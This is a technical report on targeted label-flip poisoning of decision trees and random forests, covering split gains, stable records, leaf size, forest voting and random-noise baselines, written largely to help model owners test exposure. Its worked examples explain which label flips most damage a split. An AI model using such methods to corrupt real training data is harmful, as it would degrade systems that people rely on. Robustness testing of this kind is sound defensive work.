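# Targeted data poisoning of decision trees and random forests

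## How tree models learn and what a poisoning attacker can change

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies a record by applying a sequence of tests. Each test, or split, compares one feature with a threshold ("feature 3 is at most 5") and sends the record left or right. After the last split, the record reaches a leaf, whose label is the prediction. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) count decision trees among the most effective models for tabular data, such as a spreadsheet with one row per record.

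Data poisoning means altering training data on purpose so that the resulting model makes mistakes. A tree model learns every split from its training records, so an attacker who can change some of those records can move the splits and change the predictions for inputs the attacker never touched.

To find out how exposed a tree model is to poisoning, its owner can specify what the attacker is able to do and set a budget, which is the number or share of training records the attacker may change or add. The owner then measures the damage from well-chosen changes and from an equal number of random errors. For some predictions, the owner can also prove that no change within the budget would alter them. The same methods can test someone else's claim that a model is robust.

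### How a tree grows

Training begins with all the records in a single node, the root. The algorithm scores each candidate split, keeps the best, and repeats the procedure on each of the two resulting groups of records. In the simplest version, which Calzavara and colleagues describe, a candidate is a pair $(f, v)$, where $f$ is a feature and $v$ is a value that some record at the node has for that feature. Records with $x_f \le v$ go left and the rest go right.

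The score rests on impurity, a measure of how mixed the class labels at a node are. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the records at a node are positive and a fraction $q = 1 - p$ are negative. The two usual measures, which Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, set side by side, are

$$H_{\text{entropy}} = -p \log_2 p - q \log_2 q, \qquad H_{\text{Gini}} = 2pq.$$

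(They leave the base of the logarithm open; base 2 is the common choice.) Both are zero when every record has the same label and highest at an even mix, where entropy is 1 and Gini impurity is 0.5. The gain of a split is the impurity of the node minus the average impurity of its two children, weighted by size. For a set of records $D$ that the split divides into $D_L$ and $D_R$,

$$G = H(D) - \left( \frac{|D_L|}{|D|} H(D_L) + \frac{|D_R|}{|D|} H(D_R) \right).$$

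Suppose a node has five positive and five negative records. One candidate split sends four positives and one negative left, and the other five records right. Each child has entropy 0.722, so the gain is 0.278. A second candidate sends three positives and two negatives left, for a gain of only 0.029. The algorithm keeps the first split, and would make the same choice with Gini impurity (0.18 against 0.02). The gain depends only on the class counts, not on which records make them up. A label flip, which changes a record's class label but not its features, works by altering those counts.

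This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each node and never revises it. *Decision Trees*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, explains that finding the best possible tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best". No polynomial-time method is known, so practical algorithms make locally good choices instead. Each split therefore affects everything below it, even if it was a poor choice.

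A node stops splitting when no candidate split has a positive gain, or when the node reaches a user-set limit, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of records. The node then becomes a leaf and takes the majority label of its training records. scikit-learn can also report the share of each class in the leaf as a probability.

A small tree, adapted from an example by Calzavara and colleagues, splits on $x_1 \le 10$ at its root and on $x_2 \le 5$ at the left child. It has three leaves and a depth of two.

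| Decision region | Conditions on the decision path | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1 \le 10$, then $x_2 \le 5$ | +1 |
| B | $x_1 \le 10$, then $x_2 > 5$ | −1 |
| C | $x_1 > 10$ | +1 |

The record (8, 6) goes left at the root because 8 is at most 10, then right because 6 is more than 5, and ends in B with the label −1. This sequence is its decision path. The record (12, 7) goes right at the root and gets +1 without any test of its second feature. If $x_1$ is plotted horizontally and $x_2$ vertically, C is everything to the right of a vertical line at 10, and a horizontal line at 5 divides the rest into A below and B above. With more features, the rectangles become higher-dimensional boxes, some open on one or more sides. Together the boxes form the learned partition, and the prediction is constant inside each box and can change at its edges. Moving the line at 5 affects only A and B, while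 moving the line at 10 shifts a border of all three regions.

### Forests and boosted trees

Most practical systems combine many trees. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the random forest, which adds randomness in two places. Each tree trains on its own bootstrap sample of $n$ records, drawn with replacement from the $n$ training records. At each node, the algorithm considers only a small random group of features. The trees grow to full size, and each casts one vote. On a letter-recognition dataset, Breiman measured an error of 19.8% for the individual trees and 3.5% for a forest of 100.

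A given record misses a given bootstrap sample with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 0.37 for large $n$ (Breiman rounds this to one-third). So a poisoned record has no effect on roughly a third of the trees, and it may appear more than once in the samples for some of the others. It changes the forest's answer only if it shifts enough of the combined vote, which is harder than changing one tree but not necessarily hard.

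How a forest combines its trees' predictions also matters for testing. According to the companion chapter, scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, the library averages the trees' probabilities, whereas Breiman's original method counts their votes. The two methods can give different predictions. For example, if three trees give the positive class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, voting predicts positive by two to one, but averaging gives 0.40 and predicts negative.

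Gradient boosting starts from a constant prediction and adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors of the model so far. The final score is the sum of the trees' outputs. A poisoned record that changes an early tree therefore changes the errors that every later tree has to correct, whereas in a forest the trees are trained independently. Calzavara and colleagues give this dependence between trees as the reason their attack on forests does not readily extend to boosting.

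### Who the attacker is

A spam filter trained on user reports gets some of its labels from spammers. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups that reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts are evidence that attackers can influence training labels in practice, but they don't show how tree models respond, because Gmail's defences combined several kinds of model, including a large linear classifier and a neural network.

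In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey mostly about much larger models, uses nearly the same categories for poisoning.

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, while in a targeted attack they try to change the predictions for chosen inputs and keep the rest correct. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out both kinds of attack on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter that does not use trees. They made the filter useless with access to 1% of the training messages, and used a more focused attack to stop victims from receiving particular emails. NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal an availability attack. A targeted attack can leave average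 accuracy almost unchanged, so defenders need to test for it separately. Some attackers also plant a trigger, a pattern of feature values that makes the poisoned model give the attacker's chosen label. These attackers need to control inputs at prediction time as well as training data.

An attacker's knowledge can range from black-box, where they know little or nothing about the system, to white-box, where they know the training data, the algorithm and its settings. White-box attackers may be rare in practice, but people testing their own model already have this information and can use it to simulate the worst case.

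Calzavara and colleagues tested attacks that changed between 1% and 10% of the training set, and regarded 10% as the upper bound for a realistic budget. A realistic budget depends on how the data arrive. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, which would make the attacker's budget depend on the number of accounts they control.

Attackers also differ in what they can do to a record. Flipping labels leaves the features unchanged, so the candidate splits at the root stay the same and only their gains change. An attacker who can edit features or add records can also introduce new candidate thresholds. Some attackers control the features but not the label. NIST gives the example of malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the label comes from anti-virus signatures or another outside process.

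### Why attacks that follow gradients do not carry over

Much of the poisoning literature concerns models with smooth parameters, such as linear models and neural networks. There the attacker's problem has two levels, one nested inside the other:

$$\max_{D'} \; L_{\text{test}}\big(\theta^*(D')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(D') = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, D').$$

The inner part is ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that fit the poisoned data $D'$. The outer part searches for the poisoned data, within the budget, that maximize the trained model's test error. If $\theta^*$ varies smoothly with the data, the attacker can compute how moving a poisoned record slightly would change the test error, then move the record in the direction that increases the error most. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) repeats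 this process against regression models, which predict a number instead of a class.

For an ordinary tree, this derivative is almost always zero and therefore useless to the attacker. A slight change to a training record's feature value nearly always leaves the same records on each side of every split and every test prediction unchanged. A larger change eventually alters the counts, at which point training may produce a different split and whole regions can change label at once, but the derivative does not show the attacker which direction to move the value. Label flips pose a further problem because a label cannot be changed by a small amount. Calzavara and colleagues concluded that decision trees need their own attack algorithms.

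Gradient boosting uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's current predictions to set the targets for the next tree. It still chooses that tree's splits by searching a discrete list.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents an exception, GradTree, which trains all the splits of a tree jointly by gradient descent, using an approximation to get past the steps that have no derivative. The lack of usable gradients is therefore due more to greedy training than to the tree structure, and an attacker might be able to use gradients against a model like GradTree.

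None of this protects greedy trees, because an attacker can flip a label, retrain the tree and check the result. NIST also describes transfer attacks, in which the attacker develops poisoned records on a substitute model and then uses them against the real one.

### Confidence and influence

Confidence, the clean model's certainty about a record, often comes up when people try to guess which records an attacker would pick. In a single tree, it is the share of the leaf's training records that have the record's label. For a forest, Breiman uses the margin, which is the share of votes for the right class minus the largest share for any other class. With two classes, the margin is $2P - 1$, where $P$ is the share of trees that vote correctly. A high-confidence record is one whose label has a large majority.

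Influence is how much a prediction or the model's error changes when one training record is removed or altered and the model is retrained. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines the removal version, leave-one-out influence, for a training record $z_i$ and a test record $z_{\text{te}}$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) = L(z_{\text{te}}; \theta_{D \setminus z_i}) - L(z_{\text{te}}; \theta_D),$$

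the loss on the test record after training without $z_i$, minus the loss after training on everything. A positive value means that the record was helping. (*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) subtracts in the opposite order, so signs need checking before anyone compares results.) A flip usually disturbs a tree more than a removal does, since it takes one record from one class and gives it to the other.

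Suppose region B in the small tree above holds 200 training records, 180 negative and 20 positive. Each negative record has a confidence of 0.9, yet flipping its label has almost no influence if the splits hold, because the count becomes 179 to 21 and B keeps its label. Flipping one of the positive records, which have a confidence of 0.1, does even less because it adds to the majority. But all 200 records also passed through the root. If the two best splits there were nearly tied, flipping a single high-confidence record might reverse their order and change the whole partition. The confidence of 0.9 does not measure how close those two splits were.

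*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022), which compared these methods on 22 datasets, found that removing one or very few records often made small but significant changes to the structure of the trees.

Confidence is also a poor guide to influence in trees that grow until every leaf is pure. All the training records in a leaf then have the same label, so each has a confidence of 1 regardless of its influence. In a forest, Breiman's out-of-bag votes avoid this problem by counting only votes from trees whose bootstrap sample left the record out.

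Confidence is easier to compute than influence, though, because one trained model gives it for every record, while exact leave-one-out influence takes $n + 1$ trainings, one on the full data and one with each record left out. Smooth models can avoid this retraining with an approximation based on derivatives, but *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) points out that it does not apply directly to trees, again because the splits are discrete.

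## What one changed label does to splits, paths and regions

If someone flips a single training label and retrains the tree, one class count falls by one and the other rises by one at every node on that record's decision path, which changes the gains of the candidate splits there. Nodes off the path do not contain the record, so they change only if a split above them does. The extent of the damage therefore depends on where the first changed split lies on the path from the root.

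### Three kinds of change

A changed label has the smallest effect when every split on the path stays the same. Only the class counts in the leaf change, and the prediction changes only if the majority class does. If the majority class leads by $m$ records, each flip of a majority label cuts the lead by two, so reversing the majority takes more than $m/2$ flips. Removing a majority record cuts the lead by only one, so reversing it that way takes more than $m$ removals.

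*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) gives an example with 13 records, each white or black, and one feature. The best split, $x \le 10$, sends seven white and two black records left and four black records right, so the tree classifies an input of 5 as white with probability 7/9. There are 92 ways to remove at most two records (counting the removal of none), and $x \le 10$ remains a best split in all of them. The white share of the left leaf then ranges from 5/7 to 1, so the prediction stays white. White leads by five in the original left leaf, so if the split stayed the same, reversing the majority would take three flips, by the counting rule above, or six removals.

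A flip changes more of the tree when it causes the algorithm to choose a different split partway down the path, because the algorithm then regrows the sub-tree below that node. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 training records and the small tree from the previous section. If the flip leaves the root split $x_1 \le 10$ unchanged but changes the split $x_2 \le 5$ at its left child, the algorithm finds new splits only for the 400 records at that child. Regions A and B may change, but region C cannot.

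One changed label has its widest effect when it alters a split at or near the root. Both children then receive different records, so the algorithm has to choose every split below them again, and many inputs follow new paths. An input that follows a new path can still receive the same predicted label.

*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) describes a forest that deletes training records by checking for these changes from the top down. At each node on the deleted record's path, the method updates the counts and compares the gains again. If a different split now has the highest gain, the method retrains the sub-tree at that node. If no split changes, the only other update is to the leaf.

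### One flip that reverses two splits

Calzavara and colleagues work through a node with six positive and five negative records. Its best split sends four positives and one negative left and the other six records right. This report adds the ordering below, which places the records along a single feature. It also adds the rival split and the results that follow from the ordering, all calculated from the gain formula using entropy.

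| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | − | + | + | + | + | − | − | + | − | − | + |

The best split is $x \le 5$. A rival, $x \le 4$, sends three positives and one negative left and three positives and four negatives right. The entropy of the whole node is 0.994, so the two gains are

$$G_{x \le 5} = 0.994 - \left(\tfrac{5}{11} \cdot 0.722 + \tfrac{6}{11} \cdot 0.918\right) = 0.165,$$

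$$G_{x \le 4} = 0.994 - \left(\tfrac{4}{11} \cdot 0.811 + \tfrac{7}{11} \cdot 0.985\right) = 0.072.$$

Now flip record 5 from positive to negative. The node has five positives and six negatives, which leaves its entropy at 0.994, but the gains become

$$G_{x \le 5} = 0.994 - \left(\tfrac{5}{11} \cdot 0.971 + \tfrac{6}{11} \cdot 0.918\right) = 0.052,$$

$$G_{x \le 4} = 0.994 - \left(\tfrac{4}{11} \cdot 0.811 + \tfrac{7}{11} \cdot 0.863\right) = 0.150.$$

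The rival now beats every other threshold on the feature. Record 5 lies on the mostly positive side of $x \le 5$ and on the mostly negative side of $x \le 4$, so its new label makes one split less pure and the other purer. The ranking also reverses under Gini impurity, where the scores change from 0.108 against 0.048 to 0.035 against 0.100.

The two splits can use different features. With these counts, the best split has four positives on its left and the rival has only three, so at least one positive is on the left of the best split and the right of the rival. Flipping that positive's label always reverses the ranking of the two splits.

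If the tree stops after this one split, the reversal does little harm. The threshold moves by one record, and only inputs above 4 and up to 5 change from positive to negative.

### Which flips weaken a split

The gain depends only on the counts, so there are just four possible flips for any one split: a positive or a negative label, on the left or on the right. For $x \le 5$, Calzavara and colleagues calculate these gains:

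| Flipped label | Left side (+, −) | Right side (+, −) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1 | 2, 4 | 0.16 |
| Positive on the left | 3, 2 | 2, 4 | 0.05 |
| Negative on the left | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | 0.44 |
| Positive on the right | 4, 1 | 1, 5 | 0.31 |
| Negative on the right | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | 0.07 |

Flipping a record's label weakens the split if the record is in its side's majority class and strengthens it if the record is in the minority. In this node, an attacker who wants to replace the split would therefore flip a positive on the left or a negative on the right.

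This pattern doesn't hold for every split. Under the formula, the gain rises when a flip moves the two sides' positive shares further apart and falls when it brings them closer together. When the sides have opposite majorities, as here, flipping a majority label always brings the shares closer. But suppose one side has nine positives and one negative, and the other has six positives and four negatives. Flipping a positive on the second side lowers its positive share from 0.6 to 0.5, further from the first side's 0.9. The gain rises from 0.091 to 0.147, even though the flipped record belonged to the majority on its side.

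### When confidence identifies the damaging records

If flipping majority labels causes the damage, an attacker might simply pick high-confidence records. The 11-record node is small enough to test this idea on every record. The tree stops after one split and predicts positive for feature values up to 5 and negative above. We flip each label in turn, retrain, and count how many of the 11 feature values get a different prediction.

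| Flipped record | Confidence before the flip | Best split after the flip | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | $x \le 5$ | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | $x \le 2$ | 8 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.80 | $x \le 10$ | 6 |
| 5 | 0.80 | $x \le 4$ | 1 |
| 6 | 0.67 | $x \le 6$ | 1 |
| 7, 9 or 10 | 0.67 | $x \le 1$ | 7 |
| 8 or 11 | 0.33 | $x \le 5$ | 0 |

Confidence perfectly separates the harmful flips from the harmless ones. Flipping any of the eight majority records changes the split, while flipping any of the three minority records changes nothing. But confidence ranks the harmful flips poorly. Records 2 and 5 share a leaf and a confidence of 0.80, yet flipping one changes eight predictions and flipping the other changes one. Record 7 has lower confidence than record 5, but flipping it changes seven times as many predictions. The damage depends on which competing split the flip favors, and confidence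 in the leaf does not measure that.

The idea also depends on the node being small and the alternatives there being close. In a large region that is pure or nearly pure, like region B with its 200 records, an attacker who chose records by confidence alone could flip many labels without effect, as long as the splits above stay the same and the tree cannot split the region further.

High confidence is therefore a reasonable sign only of which way flipping a label will push, and only where the two sides of a split have opposite majority labels.

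### Stable records and the size of a node

Calzavara and colleagues call a record stable at a node if flipping its label would leave the node's best split unchanged. In the example, records 1, 8 and 11 are stable and the other eight are not. A record can be stable at the root and unstable three levels down. If its label is flipped, the sub-tree that needs regrowing starts at the first node on its path where it is unstable. Their attack finds the stable records during training by calculating each candidate split's gain after every possible type of flip.

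*Machine Unlearning* (2023), a survey of methods for deleting data from trained models, describes a system called HedgeCut that applies a similar idea to removals. HedgeCut sorts splits into robust ones, which a small number of removals cannot change, and non-robust ones, for which it keeps alternative sub-trees ready. It works on extremely randomized trees, which choose their thresholds partly at random. *DynFrs* (2024) credits HedgeCut as the first method for removing training records from random forests.

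Whether a record is stable depends heavily on how many others share the node. If every count in the example is multiplied by 100, there are 1,100 records with the same proportions and the same gains. A flip that lowered the gain of $x \le 5$ by 0.113 in the original example now lowers it by about 0.0016. By the same formula, the attacker needs 46 flips before the rival split has the higher gain, all of them on positives that fall to the left of the best split and to the right of the rival.

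Research on privacy, which also needs to know how much one record can affect a model, has produced general limits of this kind. Fletcher and Islam (2016), in *Decision Tree Classification with Differential Privacy*, report that one record can change the Gini index at a node of $n$ records by at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{1}{n+1}\right)^2,$$

which is about 0.17 for 10 records and 0.002 for 1,000. The limit is for adding or removing a record. A flip amounts to one removal and one addition, so its effect could be about twice as large. *Scalable and Provably Accurate Algorithms for Differentially Private Distributed Decision Tree Learning* (2020) gives a looser limit of $20/m$ on the change in a split's gain at a node of $m$ records, using a version of Gini impurity scaled to peak at 1. That limit is no help for a node of 11 records, since it exceeds any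 possible gain, but for 10,000 records it is 0.002.

These results support the usual argument about root splits. Calzavara and colleagues reason that one flip is unlikely to change the root split, because the algorithm chooses it using all the training records, but is more likely to change splits further down, where the nodes are smaller. Brophy and Lowd similarly consider it "very unlikely" that one deletion would change the root of every tree in a forest. The trees consider different features at their roots, and the gap between the best two splits is usually too large for one record to close.

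In Brophy and Lowd's experiments on 14 datasets, their method for deleting records was on average 257 times as fast as retraining the whole forest when the records were chosen at random. To approximate the worst case, they drew 1,000 candidates each time and deleted the one that forced the most retraining, which made the method only 52 times as fast. On a bank marketing dataset, the extra retraining was especially large deeper in the trees. So most deletions left most of the structure unchanged, but a search through 1,000 records regularly found one that did not. The results may understate the effect of label flips on ordinary trees, partly because deleting a record is a milder change than flipping its label, and partly because Brophy and Lowd's trees consider only a random sample of thresholds, so fewer alternative splits score close to the chosen one.

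Other evidence suggests that owners should check the root rather than assume it is safe. For every training record, Calzavara and colleagues found the first node where the record was unstable and measured the share of the training set that node held. They averaged this share over the trees of a forest and the rounds of an attack. On Musk2 and Spambase, the average was below one half for more than 60% of records. On a wine-quality dataset, it was below one half for fewer than 30%, so most flips there would have required regrowing large parts of the trees. Because any change of split counts, however slight, the share indicates how much the algorithm has to regrow, not how many predictions change.

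Even a large root can be fragile if two of its splits are nearly tied. *Approximation Trees* (2018) presents a statistical test of whether a fresh sample would lead to the same choice between two splits. If one is truly better, enough data will always reveal it. If the two are equally good, however, chance alone separates them, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. One flip moves a gain roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Combining the two, the number of flips needed to reverse a true tie grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so it becomes a smaller and smaller share of the training set. (Such ties also make trees differ from sample to sample with no attacker involved, a problem that *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) tries to reduce.)

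Small nodes can also occur close to the root. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes a known flaw of both entropy and Gini impurity called end-cut preference, a tendency to favour splits that send almost all the records to one side. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) proves, under its assumptions, that the probability of the first split falling near the edge of the data does not vanish as the dataset grows. In the 11-record example, flipping the label of record 3, 4, 7, 9 or 10 likewise leads to a split that cuts off a single record at one end. A node's number of records and the gap between its best splits are therefore better guides to how exposed it is than its depth, which is only a rough substitute for either.

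### How depth and leaf size decide whether a wrong label gets its own box

The flips in the 11-record example did so much damage partly because the tree stopped after one split. If the tree keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, flipping record 3 still moves the root split from $x \le 5$ to $x \le 10$, but later splits separate the labels again, and every other record keeps its original prediction. The prediction changes only for inputs above 2 and up to 3, which become negative.

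With a single feature, a fully grown tree always ends with the same labelled regions, whatever the order of its splits. With several features, a different order can divide the space between the training records into different boxes, although the tree still fits every record as long as no two records with different labels have identical features. A new root split can therefore change predictions for test inputs far from the flipped record.

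The tree can isolate the wrong label because the flip creates new places to split. Brophy and Lowd point out that the best threshold on a numerical feature always lies between two neighbouring values whose records have opposite labels. A long run of negative records contains no such place. Flipping one label in the middle creates two, one on each side, and splitting at both cuts the record off. As a result, decision trees grow larger as the share of wrong labels rises, which *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) describes as a well-known phenomenon.

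Common software allows this by default. *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs* (Zhou and Mentch, 2021) reports that the randomForest package for R allows single-record leaves in classification, and that scikit-learn keeps splitting until leaves are pure or have fewer than two records.

A minimum leaf size prevents a lone wrong label from getting its own box. If every leaf must hold at least five records, at least three labels in a leaf have to be wrong before it gives the wrong answer, so the attacker has to flip several labels in the same leaf. The limit also rules out end-cut splits. In the 11-record node, requiring at least four records on each side leaves only the thresholds from 4 to 7. Only records 5 and 6, on either side of the original split, are then unstable, compared with eight records before, and flipping either one changes just one prediction.

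Even with the limit, one flipped label can still change that tree's predictions. Flipping record 7, 9 or 10 now leaves the split in place but brings the right leaf to three positives and three negatives. The algorithm that Calzavara and colleagues describe labels a tied leaf positive, so six predictions would change. A larger leaf is harder to change with one flip, but changing it alters the predictions for more inputs.

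Limiting depth or leaf size can also reduce accuracy. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) simulated points in a square where one label was common inside a circle and the other outside it, with 10% of labels wrong at random. A tree cut back to a modest size misclassified 18% of inputs, against 13% for a forest of fully grown trees and a best possible 10%, because a few straight cuts cannot follow a circle. Zhou and Mentch found shallow trees useful in forests mainly when the data were very noisy. With cleaner data, limiting the trees made little difference to accuracy. They studied ordinary noise, so their results can indicate how much accuracy forests lose when trees are limited, but not how well the limit protects against an attacker.

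### What voting absorbs

In a forest, each tree draws a different box around the same wrong label. Wyner and colleagues showed this with 400 points spread evenly over a square. The correct label was positive everywhere, but they made 80 points, chosen at random, negative. In the individual trees, the wrong labels mostly produced thin negative strips that ran in different directions from tree to tree. When the trees voted, only the places where strips from most of the trees overlapped stayed negative. A forest of 500 trees labelled 94% of the square correctly, compared with 79% for a method that copies the label of the nearest training point.

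Voting did not correct the predictions at the mislabeled points. A record appears in about 63% of bootstrap samples, and a fully grown tree trained on it will normally predict its label at that exact point. In a forest of 100 trees, the chance that more than half were trained on a given record is over 99%, by a binomial calculation. An input identical to the poisoned record will therefore almost always get the attacker's label, even though inputs a short distance away do not.

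Wyner and colleagues believe forests work well because they fit the training data this closely. Zhou and Mentch instead credit averaging and the random choice of features, and argue that forests rarely fit their training data exactly when they use bootstrap samples or predict numbers. That last claim is clearly right for numerical predictions, because the third of trees not trained on a given record pull the average away from that record's value. But a majority vote can still return a record's exact label even when some trees predict a different one, so the weakness at the poisoned point remains whichever explanation is correct.

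Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove a limit on what one record can do to any model that averages over resampled training sets. Bagging is the name for that procedure, and random forests are an example of it. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, and let $p$ be the chance that a record appears in a given sample. For any input, and with a very large number of trees, at most a share $\delta$ of the $n$ training records can each move the output by more than $\varepsilon$ when removed, provided that

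$$\delta \varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4(n-1)} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With bootstrap samples, $p$ is about 0.63, so setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 gives a limit of about 43 records, whether the training set has 1,000 records or a million. Therefore, for any one prediction, nearly every record in a large dataset has little effect on its own, however unstable the separate trees are.

The guarantee applies to a record removed at random, but an attacker would look for the 43. Soloff and colleagues show that the only general limit for the worst single record is $p$ itself, so removing one record could move the output by as much as 0.63. A model that memorizes its training points reaches this limit, and a fully grown tree behaves much like such a model at the location of a training record. Flipping a label has the same worst-case limit, because trees that never drew the record cannot change. The limit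 of 43 does not carry over as easily, since every flip creates a different training set.

A forest's voting protects it best when the wrong labels are scattered. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), indiscriminately flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels lowered a forest's accuracy by at most 0.0075 on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Two linear models lost considerably more accuracy. On the clothing images, the forest lost less at 20% than at 5%, so much of the measured loss may be chance variation.

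Chosen flips can push many trees in the same direction, so voting averages out much less of their effect. When Calzavara and colleagues flipped the most damaging 10% of labels they could find in the Spambase email data, a forest's F1 score, which combines the rates of missed spam and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.70. Their forests had at most 15 trees and did not use bootstrap samples, so every poisoned record reached every tree. Bootstrap sampling would have kept each record out of about a third of the trees, although an attacker who can add copies of a record can get it into many of those trees.

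## Random label errors as the baseline for comparison

Training labels contain mistakes even without an attack. A test that flips chosen labels therefore needs a control that flips the same number of labels at random in the same training set and retrains the model the same way. If the chosen flips do no more damage than the random ones, choosing which records to flip did not make the attack more effective.

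Most published tests of tree models use only random label errors, with no targeted attack. Calzavara and colleagues list six earlier papers that tested tree ensembles against randomly flipped labels. The gain formula predicts good results in such tests even for models that an attacker could damage with little effort, so a good result doesn't show that a model resists poisoning.

### Why random errors rarely change the best split

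The simplest model of random error is symmetric noise, in which every label flips independently with the same probability $r$, whatever the record's features or class. If a share $p$ of the records in some group are truly positive, the expected share after the noise is

$$p' = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)r = r + (1 - 2r)\,p.$$

This holds for any group of records, so it holds for both children of any split. Subtracting one child's share from the other's removes the constant $r$ and leaves

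$$p'_L - p'_R = (1 - 2r)(p_L - p_R).$$

Suppose a split sends a share $a$ of the node's records left. Putting $p = a p_L + (1-a) p_R$ into the formula for the gain, with Gini impurity, gives

$$G = 2a(1-a)(p_L - p_R)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G' = (1 - 2r)^2\, G.$$

The noise does not alter the features, so $a$ does not change. Every split at the node loses the same proportion of its gain, so the splits stay in the same order, with the same one best. The gains fall to 0.36 of their original size at $r = 0.2$ and to 0.04 at $r = 0.4$.

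In the 1,100-record version of the node from the previous section, the best split has a Gini gain of 0.108 and its rival 0.048. An attacker needs 47 well-chosen flips to reverse that order (46 if the tree uses entropy). Symmetric noise at $r = 0.2$ flips about 220 labels in the same node. The expected gains fall to 0.039 and 0.017, a gap of 0.022. The gap's standard deviation is only about 0.004, so a reversal would take a deviation of more than five standard deviations. In the original 11-record node, however, the standard deviation is about ten times as large, which is more than the gap, so random errors can easily reverse the two splits.

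Ghosh and colleagues proved the general result in 2016. Their theorem covers Gini impurity, misclassification impurity (the share of the minority class) and the twoing rule, which ranks splits exactly as Gini does when there are two classes. Label noise multiplies the gain in misclassification impurity by $1 - 2r$. It shrinks the majority's lead in a leaf by the same factor, so the leaf keeps its label as long as $r$ is below 0.5. In the limit of infinite data, the algorithm therefore learns the same tree from noisy labels as from clean ones.

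Entropy is an exception, though probably a minor one. Ghosh and colleagues construct two splits of a node that is 30% positive. The first divides the records in half, with positive shares of 0.10 and 0.50. The second sends 30% of the records left, with positive shares of 0.01 and about 0.42. On clean labels the second has the larger entropy gain (0.169 against 0.147), but at 40% noise the first does (0.0047 against 0.0042). The first split has the larger Gini gain with or without the noise. Heavy noise pushes every share towards one half, where the entropy and Gini curves have nearly the same shape, so the entropy ranking moves closer to the Gini ranking. In many simulations, however, Ghosh and colleagues found that the best split by entropy stayed the same.

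### How much data the theorem needs

"Infinite data" has to hold approximately at every node, including the leaves, and this is where the theorem parts company with common software. In a leaf that holds one record, a wrong label always gives a wrong prediction. Ghosh and colleagues show that a leaf of $n$ records keeps its label with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\rho^2 (1 - 2r)^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

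where $\rho$ is the majority's lead as a share of the clean leaf. For a pure leaf at 20% noise and a 1% risk of failure, this comes to 26 records. For a leaf divided 60 to 40 it comes to 640. The bound is loose (an exact binomial calculation for the pure leaf gives 13), but it is right that evenly mixed leaves need far more records. The bound for splits has the same form, up to a constant, with $\rho$ as the difference between the two gains, so nearly tied splits are also easy for random errors to reverse.

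Their experiments fit this account. On a synthetic two-by-two checkerboard with 20,000 training records, trees with very small leaves were not robust no matter how much data they had, while trees with at least 50 records per leaf could cope with 30% noise. In a second experiment, trees reached 95% accuracy with 400 training records at 20% noise and needed 4,000 at 40%, a tenfold increase, close to the ninefold increase the formula predicts.

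They also tested six public datasets, with at least 50 records in every leaf, 100 trees in each forest and clean test labels. Four of the six show the range of results, as average accuracy in percent over ten runs:

| Dataset | Model | No noise | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Single tree | 89.0 | 87.4 | 79.6 |
| | Forest | 91.8 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Gene splicing | Single tree | 91.4 | 89.8 | 73.6 |
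| | Forest | 94.6 | 93.0 | 81.9 |
| Breast cancer | Single tree | 92.4 | 90.5 | 83.7 |
| | Forest | 96.1 | 96.3 | 91.9 |
| German credit | Single tree | 72.1 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| | Forest | 69.0 | 69.3 | 69.2 |

At 20% noise most of the losses are small, but the flat line for the German credit forest is misleading. The larger class makes up 700 of the 1,000 records, so a model that always guessed that class would score about 70%. The forest had very little accuracy above that to lose. It helps to check the score of this constant guess before interpreting a noise curve.

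How much a forest gains by averaging out random errors depends on how similar its trees are. If the trees' outputs each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $c$, the average of $N$ trees has variance

$$c\,\sigma^2 + \frac{1 - c}{N}\,\sigma^2.$$

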